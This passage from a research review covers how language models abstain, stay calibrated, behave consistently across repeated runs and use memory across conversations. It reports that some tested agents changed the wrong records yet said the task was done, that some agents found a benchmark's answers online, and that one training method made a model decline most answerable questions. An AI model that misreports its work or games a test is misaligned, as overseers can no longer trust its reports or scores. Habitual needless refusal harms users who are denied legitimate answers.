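Kalai and colleagues proposed that the instructions state the penalty for errors, which helps only if models respond to it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. In four conditions, the instructions set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and in a fifth they stated no penalty.

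No model chose "I don't know" on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, under any condition, although it was a listed option. The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a model that gets 6% wrong loses about five points per question on average, while one that always abstains scores zero.

On the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA test, models abstained somewhat more often when wrong answers carried a penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.91% without a penalty to 20.76% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. These rates are still far too low, because a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, and accuracy without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

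The reasoning that models write out suggests that they understand the rule but fail to act on it. Given an ambiguous salary problem and a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then continued with "But if forced to choose" and gave a wrong figure, although the instructions did not force it to choose.

These models are now old, and newer ones respond more to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

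*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also shows why a rise in abstention can mislead. It tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the instructions raised abstention to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more as the threshold rises.

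Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Asking for short replies reduced abstention to 9%, and permitting abstention without giving a threshold brought it to 55%. One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, for example declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

The study then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise, but on real questions with the abstention line in place, a higher threshold raised their abstention by only about three points.

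Models of this size therefore can't be trusted to apply a threshold from instructions alone. The study did not test the largest models, so the results don't settle whether they can. Anyone who publishes such a test needs to measure abstention on the same questions at several thresholds, not just one.

### Rewards for abstaining

Training can change behaviour that instructions do not change. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared it with a reward that gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models on difficult mathematics problems, with penalties from 0 to 10. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column. Some figures were calculated from the published ones by subtraction or division.

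| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions, no documents** | | | | |
| Before this training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 |
| **The same, with retrieved documents** | | | | |
| Before this training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41.1 |
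| Reward for accuracy only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52.3 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70.3 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics** | | | | |
| Penalty 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| Penalty 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Penalty 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| Penalty 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

With retrieved documents, Llama got more questions right after training with the three-way reward than before, and far fewer wrong. The same amount of training for accuracy alone could have produced more right answers, 52.2% instead of 44.4%. The three-way reward therefore gives up 7.8 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 28.9 wrong ones. If abstaining does no harm, the trade is worthwhile for any user who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right one does good.

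Abstaining removes the first errors with little loss of right answers, but removing later errors loses many more, as Chow's analysis predicts. In the mathematics experiment, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided five wrong answers per 100 questions and lost less than one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoided 2.5 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

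Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the reward for abstaining on a single test. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 more and right answers by another 6.1.

Each of these models has one fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust its caution to the penalty stated in its instructions. Its abstention rate rose by 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

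*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a similar problem. A model trained with thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order. But when a request to keep replies to a few words came before the question, the model answered 93% of the time, regardless of what it had learned about abstaining.

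A developer can avoid being limited to the fixed level by running several models in turn. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next model whenever one abstained. This method answered 90.0% of the problems correctly and about 10% incorrectly, slightly better on both counts than the model trained without a penalty. It used an average of 1.58 queries per problem.

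### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a model to abstain, Damani and colleagues taught it to state its confidence accurately. Their reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The formula stops a model from gaining by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would get a perfect calibration score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring forecasts, a deliberate error could earn more. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

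On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with this reward was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for training on accuracy alone. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The model answers every question, so coverage is complete, and the user or a filter decides which answers to accept. On six other tests, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with accuracy training. ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the confidence scores were better calibrated but still far from reliable.

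The main drawback in this experiment was longer answers. The model wrote 249 tokens per answer instead of 92 because it reasoned about its uncertainty. When the researchers switched that reasoning off, the length fell to 113 tokens and ECE rose to 0.09, which was still much better than without calibration training.

In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This variant had the best calibration of all the methods, but its accuracy on unrelated tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

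*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a similar first step. Average accuracy over five training methods rose by more than a point, and both calibration and discrimination improved. Without reinforcement learning, however, the step lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tests from 0.66 to 0.61, which shows that training for calibration can leave a model worse at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

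When errors carry a high penalty, a model that states its confidence accurately can still do worse than one trained for that penalty. On the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their own models with one trained with the Brier reward. At a penalty of 10, the Brier-trained model answered only when its stated confidence was at least 91%, and it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. The model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. At a penalty of 1, the two approaches performed about equally well. A developer who knows the penalty for errors in advance therefore gains by training for it, while one whose users differ in how much errors matter to them has reason to prefer stated confidence.

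### Filters outside the model

A third approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared such a filter with a simpler one that uses the model's calibrated P(True) score, on the same answers to 2,000 trivia questions. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained filter showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler one, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Per 100 questions, users of the trained filter got about 11 more right answers without getting more wrong ones.

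The answers were identical, so the gain came entirely from sorting them better. AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.852. Most of the extra coverage appeared at the 85% threshold, where the simple filter had released two of 2,000 answers.

The researchers also trained the model itself to abstain, in twelve runs with rewards that depended on the threshold. Varying the reward and the training schedule made no consistent difference. The twelve runs took 23.7 hours in total, while training three copies of the filter took 1.9 hours.

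A threshold applied outside the model also changes how often the system answers, which a threshold in the instructions mostly failed to do. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a filter on rescaled P(True) scores released 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those were right. At 75% it released 17% of the answers, of which 82% were right, and at 90% it released 4%, of which 89% were right. Models that followed the "I abstain" instruction answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold.

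### Abstaining too often

A high abstention rate is not itself a fault. When *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on questions about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. Those figures don't show how many of the declined questions the models could have answered.

In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama abstained on most of the others, so it gave wrong descriptions of only 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Llama was therefore the better choice for a user who prefers silence to an error.

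Abstention is excessive when a model declines questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it failed during preparation. After they used it to train Llama on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. When trained with their own three-way reward instead, the same model solved 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% before training to 12.7%. R-Tuning had evidently taught the model more to decline by habit than to judge what it knew.

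Reinforcement learning can drift the same way, as *KARL* (2026) explains. The common method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a question is too hard, every reply is either wrong or an abstention, so the abstentions score higher. If such questions dominate early training, the model may start abstaining on everything. All the replies in a group then score the same, and learning stops. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a model abstain on every logic puzzle when the penalty was set to 20.

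Instructions can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Hintsanen told three older GPT models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Two of them stopped hallucinating on the 50 test questions, but each declined one of the ten answerable ones, a sample too small to estimate the true rate precisely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a more worrying result for GPT-4o, which abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was 10%.

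Some experiments found that training a model to abstain did not reduce its accuracy on answerable questions. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) deals with systems that discard part of a long text to save memory and may lose the passage containing the answer. After training, wrong answers to questions whose evidence had been discarded fell from 232 to 7. In all eight settings tested, the model gave at least as many right answers as before to questions it could still answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, and the model's accuracy on answerable questions rose.

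In both cases, the reason to abstain is visible in the input, which lacks a passage or a necessary detail. The wording of a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model can answer it correctly, so the model has less evidence for deciding whether to abstain. Developers can therefore expect to lose few correct answers to abstention when an assistant works from supplied documents, and more when it answers from memory.

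### Knowledge and discrimination

A model's knowledge limits how many right answers it can give, but the experiments show that it doesn't fix how many a user must give up to avoid errors. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula. If a model was wrong on a fraction r₀ of all questions before abstaining, and then answers a fraction c, the share of its answers that are wrong is

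r₀/c − (gain from better answers) − ((1 − c)/c) × (share of withheld questions it had got wrong)

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it withholds 30 answers. If 18 of the withheld answers are wrong, 22 errors remain among the other 70, or 31%. If 25 are wrong, only 15 errors remain, or 21%. The model's knowledge and coverage are the same in both cases.

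The formula shows that, of the questions declined by models trained with the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when semantic entropy was used to choose which questions the original model should decline, which required no training. On average, the trained models were no better at choosing what to decline, and their lower error rate came from better answers.

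Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added an outside filter. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the filter method gave a percentage of wrong answers 1.5 points lower on average than the three-way reward, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a filter fitted afterwards recovered most of that ability. A developer who can add a filter doesn't have to choose between training for accuracy and controlling hallucination.

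Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found information inside models that could help them decide when to abstain, but that their replies didn't reflect. Before each of ten models wrote anything, they measured the gap between its strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. This gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read selected parts of the models' internal activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by three-fifths.

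*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared its P(True) filter with a perfect filter applied to the same answers. Of the improvement a perfect filter would make over always abstaining, the P(True) filter achieved 39% at a threshold of 50%, 10% at 75% and about 2% at 90%. Where errors were penalised most heavily, most of the shortfall came from failing to recognise correct answers that the model already had.

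That gain is hardest to obtain on unfamiliar questions. When the study fitted its filter on common trivia and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the filter released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than withholding every answer. The filter that Terven and colleagues trained also scored worse than withholding every answer on a second set of questions, although its AUROC was 0.787, well above the simple filter's 0.648. It ranked the new answers fairly well but overestimated how likely they were to be right, which a developer could correct by using questions that users actually ask to rescale its scores.

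## Tests of repeatability

An assistant can answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Testing each question only once can't reveal this, so researchers run the same task several times, and some also reword it or change the conditions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated tries. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. (Here k is the number of tries. Earlier sections used the letter for the cost of a wrong answer.) With a single try, both equal ordinary accuracy. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its tries are independent, then over four tries

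pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%

pass^4 = 0.9⁴ = 65.6%.

Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works. If an airline's agent answers the same refund request from four customers and nobody checks the answers, all four must be right, so the airline needs to know pass^4, the chance that every attempt succeeds.

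Real tries are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten. Its accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 90%, because further tries never change a result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that differences in difficulty, or any other condition that the tries share, raise pass^k and lower pass@k compared with independent tries. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the independence assumption on agents and found systematic violations.

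In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A try counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries. If the tries had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, and on the remaining tasks it succeeded about 36% of the time. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4% of tries, nine points below Claude, but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time, 30 points below.

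Failures can be just as persistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, ran each task three times. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it must have solved each task on all three tries or on none. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results across runs. In the rest, the model always succeeded or always failed.

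### Easy questions in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, combines repetition with rewording. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, clause order or the layout of a picture. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

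The score for a prompt is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right. With c right answers, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Six right answers score 1, five score 1/3, four score 1/15, and three or fewer score 0. Multiplying the four prompts' scores gives the score for the family, which is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all right. A model that gives 23 right answers out of a family's 24 therefore gets only a third of a point. The headline score is the average over all families.

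The table shows the five best models, whose family scores average 85.8%, and three others.

| Model | Single try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | Four tries at each of four prompts, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
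| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

A model with consistent results can still have a low family score. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly changed between repeats of the same prompt. It lost most of its points on a few prompts that it consistently got wrong, each of which caused a whole family to fail. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts with mixed results. The 85.8% therefore reflects repeated mistakes as well as unstable answers.

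Rewording the prompts mattered, but perhaps less than the design suggests. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. Models tended to fail on the same prompt in a family, whereas random effects of wording would have made different models fail on different prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt and did much better on the other three. Some prompts were evidently harder for models than others in the same family, although the writers had tried to keep the difficulty equal.

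About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning did little to fix these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

These scores are not error rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They screened the variants in a similar way with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after this selection, so the researchers did not choose the prompts to catch them, but they may share the weaknesses of older models.

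People also got some of the questions wrong. Four people attempted each seed without a calculator or other tools, and a family stayed in the test only if at least three of them got its seed right. On the final seeds, they were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores. The researchers did not ask people the same questions repeatedly or show them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

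### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer and changes a database of bookings under the airline's rules, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer with some effort. Each question takes several steps, such as finding a fact online, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation, and has a short answer that a program can check.

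The researchers ran each task five times and computed twelve measures under four headings.

| Heading | Measures | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the outcome, the kinds of action, the order of actions and the resources used stay the same | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Simulated failures in about 20% of tool calls, altered formats and five rewordings |
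| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | The agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Another language model read the record of each run |

Accuracy rose faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

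Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. The researchers switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, so the same agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

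Most agents handled failed tools and altered data formats well. Reworded instructions caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to the wrong websites.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, excluding low-confidence tasks raised the success rate on the remaining tasks for only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. An airline using any of the other 13 models would have gained little by passing low-confidence cases to its staff.

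Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation.

The researchers keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate requirement, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

However, their safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent scores 0.99 if it commits the most serious kind of violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks, or minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. An airline would want to know how many violations occurred at each severity level, which the study also reports for τ-bench.

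The τ-bench figures come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 after another team found errors in them. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026. Some agents had found GAIA's answers, for example on websites that host copies of the test. The final version of the study closes these loopholes, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that publishes the scores.

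### Whether repeatability is a separate good

The study's outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The table shows this score, pass@4 and pass^4 for four hypothetical agents whose repeated attempts at a task are independent.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
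| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The tracker contains a real case close to the last row. Its least accurate agent succeeded on only 16.7% of tries but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71. The formula measures regularity separately from success, as its designers intended, so an agent can score higher by failing consistently, which is no reason to use it.

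The formula also weakens the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Going from 20% to 80% success leaves the score unchanged at 0.36. Robustness also had little room to rise, since most of the agents already scored above 0.9. The scoring method therefore explains some of the lag, but not the poor discrimination on GAIA, which the study measures independently of consistency.

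An earlier version of the formula had a more basic fault, which four readers pointed out. It scored every task with mixed results as zero, whether the agent succeeded in one of five runs or in four. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's February 2026 article about the study, reports consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which predate the correction. The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87.

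pass^k avoids rewarding failure, but it still leaves the question of what repeatability adds to accuracy. If a user simply accepts every result, it adds nothing to the total. Out of 100 tasks, 80 successes and 20 equally harmful failures come to the same sum whichever tasks fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls single-try success a central measure of practical performance, because users want a task solved without having to ask again.

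Repeatability is valuable when users can learn which tasks an assistant fails on. If a right result earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, an assistant that fails on a random 20 of 100 tasks scores 80 − 180 = −100. If the 20 failures are always the spreadsheet tasks, the user can do those herself and keep the 80 points from the rest. Repeatability also matters for fairness, since two customers with the same claim should get the same refund.

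When someone can check results easily, though, erratic failure is better than consistent failure. An agent that fails at random on a fifth of tries will succeed at least once in four tries 99.8% of the time, while one that always fails on the same fifth of tasks will still succeed on only 80% of tasks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single tries. Over 20 tries, it succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks and every time on only 10.9%. A company with an automatic check could get much more out of this model than its single-try success rate suggests. This works only when a failed try does no damage, as with a draft program, and not when the agent could, for example, refund the wrong customer.

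How much a buyer learns from repeatability, beyond accuracy, depends on the test. On *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the 18 models by family score gives almost the same order as ranking them by single-try accuracy, and only two pairs of neighbours swap places. On the business tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often than GPT-6 Astra (65.4% against 58.3%), but the spread of their results across tasks implies an outcome consistency of about 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.86 for Astra. Astra's failures were concentrated in fewer tasks, which a company could identify and give to its staff.

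### Better models and wanted variety

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeatability needs separate attention, although they agree that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. They point out that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They say that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day makes about ten mistakes daily.

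The point about harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply, because an airline's refund requests don't get harder when researchers write a new test. Recent results on easy questions also partly support the objection. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, single-try accuracy on *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. General progress may therefore make separate tests unnecessary for simple tasks well before it does for long ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years if it continued in a straight line, but they doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

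The other objection is that users sometimes want variety. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas doesn't want the same five every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. The researchers reply that their measures are not universal goals, and that developers can weight them differently or leave some out. Defining repeatability as getting equally good results each time also removes much of the conflict. A writing assistant can produce a different story each time and still be repeatable if all the stories are good. The conflict remains for measures that compare the agent's steps, since varying the route lowers the score even when every route works.

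### Agents with and without supervision

An agent needs to be more repeatable when nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose suggestions a programmer can reject, with customer service bots, whose replies go straight to the customer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in customer service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it enters service.

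Supervision helps only if the supervisor can see the mistake. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records. Some agents updated the wrong record or applied the wrong status, and could still report that the job was done. A manager who reads only the closing message would approve such a run. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the records from before and after the run, which takes longer and may use up much of the time the agent saved.

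## Tests of memory across conversations

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developer gives it a memory. ChatGPT, Claude and many agents now have one.

### How an assistant remembers

*MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a user who moves from Delhi to Mumbai. Suppose she asks in March for a dentist near her flat in Delhi, then mentions in July that she has moved.

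The assistant first has to decide what to keep. The user asked about dentists and mentioned her city only in passing, as users often do. The assistant then has to store the whole conversation, a single exchange, or a short fact such as "lives in Delhi". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *LongMemEval* and found that single exchanges worked better than whole conversations. Short facts lost detail and lowered the overall score, but they helped with questions that combine several conversations.

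When she later asks for a plumber, the assistant has to find the note about her city among everything it has stored. It usually searches for notes with similar words or a similar meaning, and this search can fail without any sign that it has. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces step by step a case in which a user asked how many different doctors they had visited. The correct answer was three, but a simple system fetched ten past conversations, missed all three that mentioned a doctor, and replied that it had no record of any visits.

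The hardest decision comes in July, when the assistant has to judge whether a new statement replaces an old one. "I've moved to Mumbai" should replace Delhi as her current home, but the assistant still needs the old entry in case she asks where she used to live. "I stay in Delhi when I visit family" should not replace any entry. For each new statement, the system that Dutta and colleagues built can add it as support for an existing entry, replace the entry and keep the old version as history, open a second entry for a different setting, or start a new topic. If a statement conflicts with an entry but has no word such as "moved" to signal a change, the system sets it aside as an exception until something similar comes up again.

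Other products are less careful with the past. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, report that Mem0, a widely used memory product, overwrites the old value and keeps no history, while its competitor Zep marks the old value as no longer valid. (Zhu and Wu are describing rivals of their own product.)

She may also ask the assistant to forget her old address. It then has to work out which notes she means and stop using them. MilaMem, a research prototype described in *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), hides the matching notes from search but keeps them in a log, and it does not guarantee that it finds every mention. The last step is to use what it remembers in an answer, which includes recognising when a memory is irrelevant to the question.

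### A long prompt or a separate store

A developer can skip most of these steps by putting past conversations straight into the prompt. Goel and colleagues compared this method with four separate memory stores, using GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off for all of them. They filled the prompt with as much recent history as fitted within a fixed limit. This method came first on LoCoMo, a test built on ten long conversations, with 94%. On histories of 500,000 and a million tokens, where most of the history no longer fitted in the prompt, it scored about 30%, while the separate stores scored 44% to 60%.

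On the tests of recall, the long prompt used 98,000 to 238,000 tokens per question, and the separate stores used 1,200 to 12,000. But the stores have to process each conversation in advance. On LongMemEval, the test that Wu and colleagues created, Mem0 took 813 seconds per question in total, and the long prompt took less than three.

A larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) would delay the problem of length, but the model would still have to work out which statements are current. If a transcript contains both "my flat in Delhi" and "I've moved to Mumbai", the model has to do this again for every question.

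### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | What happens to the user who moved |
|---|---|
| Forgotten | The assistant asks where she lives, though she has told it |
| Outdated | In August it recommends a plumber in Delhi |
| Contradictory | It keeps both cities as her current home and uses either one |
| Invented | It says she moved to join a bank, which she never mentioned |
| Wrong person or setting | It gives her sister's address as hers, or treats a family visit to Delhi as a move back |
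| Used where irrelevant | It brings up Mumbai when she asks about Roman history |

The last failure can occur even when the memory is accurate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. The assistant retrieves the stored preference because it and the request both concern music, and suggests fast tracks.

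### Simple recall

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history. In the standard version, each history has roughly 40 to 60 conversations and about 115,000 tokens. A longer version has 500 conversations per history. LongMemEval hides the facts in ordinary requests. For example, a user reveals that they have a new car by asking about insurance. The questions cover single facts, facts spread over several conversations, dates, and facts that have changed. Thirty of the questions are about things the user never said, and the correct answer to these is "I don't know".

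In August 2024, ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58% of a sample of these questions from its memory, even though the histories were about a tenth of the standard length. GPT-4o answered 92% when it could read the conversations directly. ChatGPT usually recorded the facts, then lost some of them when it compressed its notes.

The best systems now answer almost all of the 500 questions correctly. Chanhnourack's system, which passes selected conversations to Claude Opus 5, scored 479 and 475 in two runs. Chronos had already scored 478, and Zhu and Wu report the equivalent of 478 for their system. These gaps are too small to rank the systems. When Chanhnourack had the same 500 answers graded again, three verdicts changed. He also developed his system on these questions, so it may do worse on new ones.

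In the better run, the system correctly answered all 150 questions about a single conversation, 96% of those about changed facts and 91% of those that combine several conversations. Much of this performance depends on the model that reads the retrieved text. When Chanhnourack gave the same material to other models, their scores ranged from 93 to 479, although some of these models also had different tools and instructions.

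Goel and colleagues got much lower results. Their best memory system scored 73% on LongMemEval, with a cheaper model and different prompts. A buyer therefore can't assume that a memory product will reach 95% with another model.

### Changed and deleted facts

Recalling a fact that never changes is the easiest memory task. When Goel and colleagues tested the same systems on harder tasks, the systems scored much lower.

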